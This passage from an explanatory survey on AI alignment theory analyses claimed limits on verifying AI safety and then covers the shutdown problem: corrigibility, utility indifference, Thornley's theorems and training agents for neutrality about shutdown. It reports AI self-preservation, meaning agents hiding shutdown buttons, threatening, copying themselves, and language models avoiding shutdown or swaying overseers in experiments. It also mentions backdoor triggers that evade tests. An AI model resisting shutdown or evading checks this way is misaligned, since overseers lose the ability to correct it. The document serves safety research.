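The missing premise is *black-box access*, which means that a checker can only choose inputs and observe outputs. A checker with *white-box access* can also read the parameters. If P = NP, a white-box checker could decide in polynomial time whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear condition everywhere in a bounded region. Agarwal's claim that the limit on queries would remain even if P = NP is therefore true only for black-box checkers.

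Even a black-box checker does well on the one-parameter example, by testing the single input 0.05. If the output is 1, then $\theta$ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, the checker rejects the classifier. The only aligned classifier it rejects is the one with $\theta$ exactly 0.05.

Agarwal nevertheless derives a minimum error. With $n$ queries, a sound checker supposedly has to reject aligned classifiers whose parameters fill an interval of length at least

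$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

The proof puts the border between aligned and misaligned wherever the checker's inputs leave the largest gap. A real checker knows the definition it is checking, so it can put an input at the border. The proof also assumes that the checker fixes all its inputs in advance. If it chooses each input after seeing the previous output, it can halve the remaining range with each query. Nine queries then locate $\theta$ to within 1/512, although the formula gives a minimum error of 1/20.

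The black-box limit does apply to more complicated systems. For example, an assistant with a secret trigger phrase passes every test that omits the phrase. The theorem applies to an outside auditor who can only send prompts, and to a developer who has the weights but only runs tests. It is a good argument for giving auditors the weights. It does not rule out certifying a system by analyzing its weights, though that analysis is still NP-hard, and Agarwal lists as an open question how much anyone can soundly and quickly verify about today's language models.

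Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bound propagation, which calculates a guaranteed range for the values in each layer, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the limit on queries, but interval bound propagation uses the network's weights and makes no queries. It can fail because its ranges are too wide.

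An exact check of this network is easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines cut the square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and there are at most 564 corners to check. Finitely many inputs are enough here because the weights can be used to calculate which ones matter. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may violate the condition somewhere, in which case the checker was right not to certify the whole square.

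### The procedures offered for each pair

Agarwal says that each pair of properties is achievable and names a procedure for each:

| Pair | Procedure | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | May take exponential time |
| Sound and fast | Bound propagation over a limited region | Says nothing about other inputs |
| Complete and fast | A pass mark on a proxy score | Passes systems that exploit the proxy |

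The exact solvers come closest to meeting the original definitions, at least for linear conditions on bounded inputs. Bound propagation is sound only if "aligned" means aligned within the chosen region. A test that requires a minimum proxy score is complete only if "aligned" means scoring well, because it fails aligned systems with low scores. The only procedure in the paper that is complete and fast by the original definitions is a degenerate one that always answers "aligned".

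Agarwal advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs and conditions the guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. This advice doesn't depend on the trilemma.

### What Rice's theorem does not forbid

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and can design programs to make this easy. Suppose a learned model proposes insulin doses for a pump, and the last line of code reduces any dose above two units to two. The proof that the pump never gives more than two units at once takes one sentence and doesn't mention the model, so it remains valid if the company retrains the model.

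Builders can also deliver each program with a proof of its safety. A checker then only has to verify the proof, which takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. The checker is sound but incomplete, since it rejects safe programs whose builders have no proof. That is often acceptable, because builders can redesign a program until they can prove it safe.

The harder problem is finding a condition worth proving. A pump that never delivers insulin also satisfies the two-unit limit. "Never gives more than two units" is easy to write in code, but nobody has an exact definition of "never gives advice that a good doctor would regret".

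### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses five groups of theorems to argue that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao defines a policy's *alignment error* as the share of inputs on which the policy acts unsafely.

One theorem is about checking whether this error is zero. Given a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is *coNP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. A single unsafe input proves that the policy is not perfectly safe, but there may be no short proof that it is. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can check every such policy for perfect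 safety.

Yao's proof covers only error tolerances below $2^{-m}$, which with $2^m$ equally likely inputs means zero error, although Yao says the result also holds for nonzero errors. The range it covers shrinks as $m$ grows, so Yao is wrong to claim that a tolerance of one in a billion "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, which means at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger $m$, the theorem doesn't rule out testing on random inputs. This is expensive, because it takes about seven billion inputs without a failure to give 99.9% confidence that the error is below one in a billion.

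In another theorem, Yao claims that safe policies have *measure zero*, so randomly chosen parameters have no chance of being safe. Yao gives each policy a safety margin that changes continuously with its parameters, and calls the policy safe if the margin is at least $\varepsilon$. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push the margin below $\varepsilon$. But because the margin is continuous, a small enough change can't do that if the margin is $3\varepsilon$. Any policy with a margin above $\varepsilon$ is therefore surrounded by other safe policies, which together have positive volume. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. That standard is looser than the theorem's, but safe policies were rare under it rather than of measure zero.

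Yao also argues from three axioms that training almost never reaches a safe policy: the set of safe policies is extremely thin, training starts from random parameters with a smooth distribution (so it almost never starts inside that set), and typical training paths miss extremely thin sets. The argument adds little to these axioms, and the third is doubtful because training is directed toward a target. For example, training that minimizes $x^2+y^2$ moves toward the point (0, 0) from any start, even though a random curve in the plane will almost surely miss it.

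### Questions a system cannot answer about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system can have at most two of three properties. In an earlier version they wrote of safety and artificial general intelligence instead of accuracy and human-level reasoning. The current definitions are:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
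- It is *trusted* if certain people assume that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

For the proof, let $A$ be a system that judges whether programs stop, and let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code. If $A$ outputs "$G$ stops", $G$ runs forever. If $A$ outputs anything else, $G$ stops at once. An accurate $A$ can't output "$G$ stops", because $G$ would then run forever. It must output something else, so $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be accurate can conclude that $G$ stops, but $A$ can't output that answer. This version assumes that $A$ always finishes, and the full proof removes that assumption.

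The proof is correct, but it depends on people trusting $A$. Without trust, they can prove only that $G$ stops if $A$ is accurate, which $A$ can prove too. Trust lets them add the premise that $A$ is accurate and conclude that $G$ stops. $A$ can't act on that premise without making it false. If $A$ is inaccurate, their conclusion about $G$ may be wrong.

People can be in the same position when a question is about them, such as "Will Alice avoid answering yes to this question?" If Alice answers yes, she is wrong. If she doesn't, the correct answer is yes, which her friends can give without being more intelligent than she is. Similarly, a second AI system that trusts $A$ can answer the question about $G$. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and their definition of "human-level" would be a poor basis for that argument. A program that tosses a coin between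 "stops" and "doesn't stop" is human-level, since it always has some chance of being right. A system can also lose its human-level status just because people start to trust it.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other properties of behavior, such as never entering a harmful state, as long as $A$ always finishes and is itself harmless. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit $T$, there is a program that won't stop within $T$ steps. People who trust $A$ can show this in a few lines, while $A$ needs almost $T$ steps to reach an answer.

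Each system has a question it cannot answer. An improved system can answer the question about $A$, but it cannot answer a new question about itself. A developer who uses $A$ to screen other programs loses completeness on programs built to consult $A$ and do the opposite of what it predicts. The developer would lose little by rejecting those programs.

### Impossibility that depends on a conjecture

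Many results about difficult computations are conditional. They show that a fast method would contradict a conjecture, so they lose their support if the conjecture turns out to be false. One such conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), was shown to be false in October 2026.

ETH is about *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part clauses can be true. According to ETH, there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for $n$ variables. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For $m$ clauses it is

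$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $cn$ for every constant $c > 0$, so ETH and its stronger version, SETH, are both false. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models found such an algorithm on October 16 without human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

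Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH could still be true, but they now need proofs that don't rely on those hypotheses. For example, ETH implies that no algorithm can find a group of $k$ mutually connected points in a network much faster than trying all groups of that size.

P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The new 3-SAT algorithm takes less than exponential time, though it is still far slower than polynomial time. Because 3-SAT is NP-hard, the algorithm illustrates an old warning that NP-hardness alone doesn't imply exponential time. Hardness alone therefore doesn't support Yao's inference from coNP-completeness that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe, or Sahoo and colleagues' exponential claim about RLHF.

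The status of a claim about checking therefore depends on its premise:

| Claim | Premise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm decides for every program whether it is harmful | Programs may run forever | Proved |
| No finite set of tests exposes every hidden trigger | Black-box access | Proved |
| No polynomial-time checker is right about every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Premise open |
| A check takes exponential time because 3-SAT does | ETH | Premise false |

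The refutation doesn't make it easy to check networks. Fortnow explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a large network into a formula may also add too many. Even for 3-SAT, the algorithm is no help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

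People who rely on a conjecture should also know why others believe it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, includes notes from about two years earlier that give two main reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for problems like 3-SAT, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. For a conjecture about how fast one can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the notes cite only the failed attempts. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, and SETH lasted another ten years.

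### What a machine-checked proof settles

OpenAI and Anthropic both provided proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. A person still has to read the file to check that those definitions and axioms mean what they should. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that it states the intended result correctly, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

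Lean also requires details that people skip. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof about randomized algorithms in which one step requires only that a few simple bit operations be fast. He had never mentioned this step because it was obviously true, but he found it very complicated to formalize.

That strictness would help with the alignment theorems. To write Agarwal's argument about queries in Lean, one would have to specify whether the checker receives $\theta$ or only a list of outputs. Lean would reject the step from equal outputs to equal verdicts if the checker receives $\theta$, and accept it if the checker receives only outputs, in which case every reader could see that the argument assumes black-box access. Yao reported in 2025 that a Lean version of *The Alignment Trap* was in progress. Lean would reject the step about small changes in the argument that safe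 policies have measure zero. But it could accept the theorem that training misses the safe policies, because that conclusion follows from the axioms.

Lean can't check whether a definition of alignment describes what people want. In the part of Agarwal's proof that uses Rice's theorem, the example of an aligned system is a function that outputs 1 for every input. This function gets a perfect alignment score, and Lean would accept it.

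## Shutdown and usefulness: theorems whose premises guide design

Because a checker can miss a dangerous system, people also want to be able to switch a system off once it misbehaves. A common informal claim is that the better an AI agent is at pursuing goals, the more it will resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent only needs a goal that it can achieve better while it is running, not a survival instinct. Under this claim, usefulness conflicts with *shutdownability*, meaning that the agent shuts down when people want it to.

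### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or report the fault
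- preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems

In a small version of the problem, an agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It maximizes the expected value of a utility function $U$. The programmers have a possibly flawed function $U_N$ for normal work and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down after the button is pressed, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise maximizes $U_N$.

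The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a warehouse robot's normal work is worth 10 points, and the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. The robot can give up one point of normal work either to hide the button, so that nobody presses it, or to provoke the programmers, which raises the probability to 90%.

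| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 9 | 18.9 |

The robot leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. But the value of working changes as the robot learns more, so a fixed reward won't stay right. *Utility indifference*, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward for each first action $a$ by

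$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a].$$

The robot then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when told to and won't give up utility to hide the button. However, it chooses its first action by the value of $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$, as if nobody would ever press the button.

This breaks the requirement about successors. Suppose the robot writes software for a crane, and the software is worth 10 points without a stop command and 9.9 with one. $U_S$ assigns −1,000 points to a crane that keeps swinging after a shutdown, but $f(a)$ fully offsets that loss, so the robot leaves out the stop command to gain 0.1 points. *Human Control* (2023) represents this danger by distinguishing the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down.

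The requirement not to cause a press fails too. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which raises the expected utility given no press to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time.

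Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they find the successor problem harder because compensating the agent is central to the technique. Their theorems rule out only a narrow class of systems, those that use badly chosen fixed rewards or one adjustment formula, and don't prove that every utility function fails.

### Thornley's three theorems

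Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results about a much larger class by making assumptions about an agent's preferences rather than its utility function. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of situations and actions. A *lottery* assigns probabilities to trajectories, based on the agent's own beliefs. At some point the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and this choice affects only the probability of a press. The First Theorem has six premises:

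| Premise | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and takes that into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, if all else is equal |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other doesn't matter to it |
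| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Suppose interfering lowers the probability of a press from 50% to 10%. By the third premise, interfering is neither good nor bad in itself, so the agent is choosing between the same outcomes at different probabilities. By Better Chances, it picks the option that makes its preferred outcome more likely.

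This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if it also satisfies *Completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can discover zero to five of them in either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the trajectories are the same length. It then strictly ranks the long trajectories, so it can be indifferent between a given short trajectory and at most one long one. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of them. With 100 possible totals instead of six, it must have a preference in at least 9,900 of 10,000 pairs.

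The Third Theorem is about the price an agent will pay, since manipulating a button usually takes time and energy. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when someone presses the button. In a simplified form with two steps, a patient agent would give up $e$ units now to gain $ke$ later, and would refuse $e$ more now if it cost $le$ later:

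$$\langle i-e,\;j+ke\rangle\succ\langle i,\;j\rangle\succ\langle i+e,\;j-le\rangle .$$

By Completeness, the agent ranks $\langle i,\text{shutdown}\rangle$ above, below or level with $\langle i,j\rangle$. By Transitivity, it follows that

$$\langle i-e,\;j+ke\rangle\succ\langle i,\;\text{shutdown}\rangle\quad\text{or}\quad\langle i,\;\text{shutdown}\rangle\succ\langle i+e,\;j-le\rangle .$$

So the agent would sacrifice $e$ units either to stay on or to be shut down. Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 50 facts today before a shutdown tomorrow, or spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow. If a fact tomorrow counts half as much as one today, the 101 facts are worth 50.5, so the agent gives up today's 50. If a fact tomorrow counts 90% as much, it would give up as many as 90 facts today. The theorem doesn't show that the agent could prevent the shutdown by giving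 up that many facts.

### Which premises to drop

The theorems show a designer where to look for an exception, which the claim that useful agents resist shutdown does not. An agent that never manipulates its shutdown button must violate at least one premise. Thornley therefore asks of each premise whether a useful agent could violate it, and whether that would keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley initially found no premise for which both answers were clearly yes. For instance, an agent that violates Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead.

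A designer can also relax a requirement instead of a premise. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops the requirement that an AI not cause a shutdown. It proposes AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which do useful work as a means to that end.

| Design | What it drops | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | Successors may ignore shutdown commands |
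| Impatient agent | Patience | The agent is less useful |
| Trained aversion to manipulation | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion may not cover new methods |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | The requirement not to cause shutdown | The agent may misbehave to get shut down |
| No preference between trajectories of different lengths | Completeness | The agent forgoes some gains from running longer |

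The most disputed premise is indifference to attempted manipulation. A developer could reward an agent for leaving the shutdown button alone, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident this would work. An agent that learns not to block a person's way to the button may still make threats, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Its aversion to manipulation may also be too weak to resist an unusually attractive opportunity. Soares and colleagues similarly object that an agent penalized for manipulation still has an incentive to search for methods that the penalty's definition misses.

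In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to stop. A dog that would rather eat something off the street may still drop it on command. An emphatic shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Thorstad argues that an agent needs to be trained to have a special aversion to button manipulation only if it is otherwise disposed to ignore such warnings.

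That is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe. As a design, though, it makes shutdown depend on the agent having learned to care about people in the right way, and the shutdown button is meant for cases where it hasn't. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how to do so. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them.

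Evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through math problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to comply. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the resistance, but the models had little to gain in this task from ignoring a clear request.

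Other theorems reach their conclusion by counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed, roughly, that most ways of rearranging an agent's values make it avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Thornley's theorems avoid this objection because they apply to every agent that satisfies the premises.

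### An agent that doesn't pay to change when it stops

Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) recommends training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent prefers five facts to four if both trajectories end at the same time, but has no preference between trajectories that end at different times. Here, an agent "prefers" X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

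Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between a short trajectory with four facts and a long one with four facts would prefer the long one if a fifth fact were added to it. A POST agent would still choose between them at random even then. The Second Theorem therefore does not apply to a POST agent, because improving one of two such options does not make the agent prefer it.

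Choosing at random whether to be shut down would be a poor safety feature, but a deployed agent rarely chooses an exact length. It chooses among lotteries, and there POST is supposed to lead to *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never pays a cost to make one length more likely than another. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test this with choices like the following, in which an AI is drafting a mayor's speech:

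| | Probability of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time delaying shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score delays the shutdown. A neutral agent compares the scores at each length, 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and does nothing.

Deriving Neutrality from POST takes further premises, mainly that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) compare an agent without this trait to someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Getting from Neutrality to shutdownability takes another premise, that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every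 possible trajectory length and better at one or more. Neutrality doesn't rule out resistance that sacrifices nothing. Thornley and colleagues call the overall argument plausible but "somewhat speculative".

### Exploitable, or less competent

Incomplete preferences may let others exploit an agent. Suppose an agent has a short plan that yields six facts. It has no preference between that plan and a long one that yields five, so it may swap them. It also has no preference between the long plan and a short one that yields five, so it may swap again and end up with a short plan that yields one fact fewer than the original. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agents therefore follow strategies that are worse than others available to them. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses theorems to argue against this claim.

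An agent can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. In the example, it would make the first swap and refuse the second. But it would then always keep the long plan rather than make a free swap for the short one with the same number of facts, as if it preferred longer trajectories. This doesn't violate Neutrality, but it shows why a designer has to test an agent over sequences of choices.

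The loss of competence is easier to measure. In the speech example, Neutrality lowers the score by half a point. Thorstad points out that the loss can be as large as one likes. If an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a longer one, choosing each length half the time yields 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent gets 100. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. The defense is that an agent can do good work at every length without trying to change it. Whether that is enough depends on the task. If a dead battery counted as a shutdown, for example, a neutral robot wouldn't spend working time on recharging.

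### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues expect POST to be easier to train than an aversion to manipulation, because a developer can see how long a trajectory lasted, while no simple rule identifies manipulation. Their method puts an agent through the same task many times and pays less for lengths it has chosen often. On run $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

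where $N$ counts earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long one in its first three runs gets 0.85 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.17 times for the short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at whichever length it chose.

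The 2024 study tested this on simple agents in small grids with coins and a button that delayed the end of the game. In the main example, a game lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Ten agents trained with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 131,072 runs. The study measured neutrality by *entropy*, which is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

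Cullen and colleagues extended the test to neural-network agents, which they trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested on grids the agents hadn't seen. They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks.

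| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent (2024) | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

For the language models, "ordinary" means before the extra training. The neural networks became more useful on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids.

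In practice, a developer might not know $m$, the most an agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left $m$ out and made one coin up to ten times as valuable as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5. An entropy of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time, but they argue that even this little randomness is enough for the step to Neutrality.

The more important test is whether models trained on fixed lengths also refuse to pay for a later shutdown in choices like the one about the mayor's speech, which they had not been trained on. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to postpone shutdown 47% of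 the time, down from 91%.

These results support the prediction that POST leads toward Neutrality, but a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence its shutdown. As a side effect, the training also made Llama reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length. The models only picked answers to written questions, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves tests on agents that carry out real computer tasks for later work.

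### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with utilities under which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a ranking of this kind. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. Higher-ranked scores have such large weights that lower-ranked scores can't override them. This design drops the premise that the agent is indifferent to button manipulation.

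A more patient agent needs larger weights. Suppose the task gives at most 1 point per step and disobeying an order loses the agent 10 points, so disobeying for a single step's reward is never worthwhile. But if the agent values each future step at 99% of the one before, its future rewards are worth up to 100 points, and the penalty has to exceed 100. At 99.9%, it has to exceed 1,000.

Nayebi's first theorem proves that corrigibility holds exactly in one round of an *off-switch game*, in which a person may turn the machine off and neither the person nor the machine has all the facts. A later theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents, which is where utility indifference failed. It allows for imperfect training. If each learned score has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the agent's plans are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the probability of violating any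 safety requirement stays below a bound, and people still benefit overall.

Thornley's doubt about trained aversions applies here too. A mean squared error of 0.0001 allows a score to be wrong by a full point on one input in 10,000, and those inputs may be the ones where the agent has found a new way to disable its switch. Nayebi acknowledges that learning accurate scores is the main remaining problem, and that the risk of reward hacking then depends on how well the data and tests cover the possible cases.

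If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, the attacker could make the violation depend on whether some program ever halts. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi gives a randomized check that runs in polynomial time. This doesn't affect the corrigibility theorems, which concern agents built to the design.

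### What designers can change

After CAP, engineers couldn't eliminate network partitions, so they weakened consistency and worked out which guarantees survive. Thornley's proposal similarly weakens a requirement, asking an agent to be useful for each length of time it might run rather than to gain from running longer. It also changes the Completeness premise, which is possible because Completeness describes the agent, and a designer can influence the agent, whereas lost messages are a fact about the network.

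The weaker database guarantees, such as read committed, came with algorithms that provably provide them. Thornley and colleagues have proved that the best policy under their reward is neutral between trajectory lengths, but not that training finds this policy or that it carries over to new situations.
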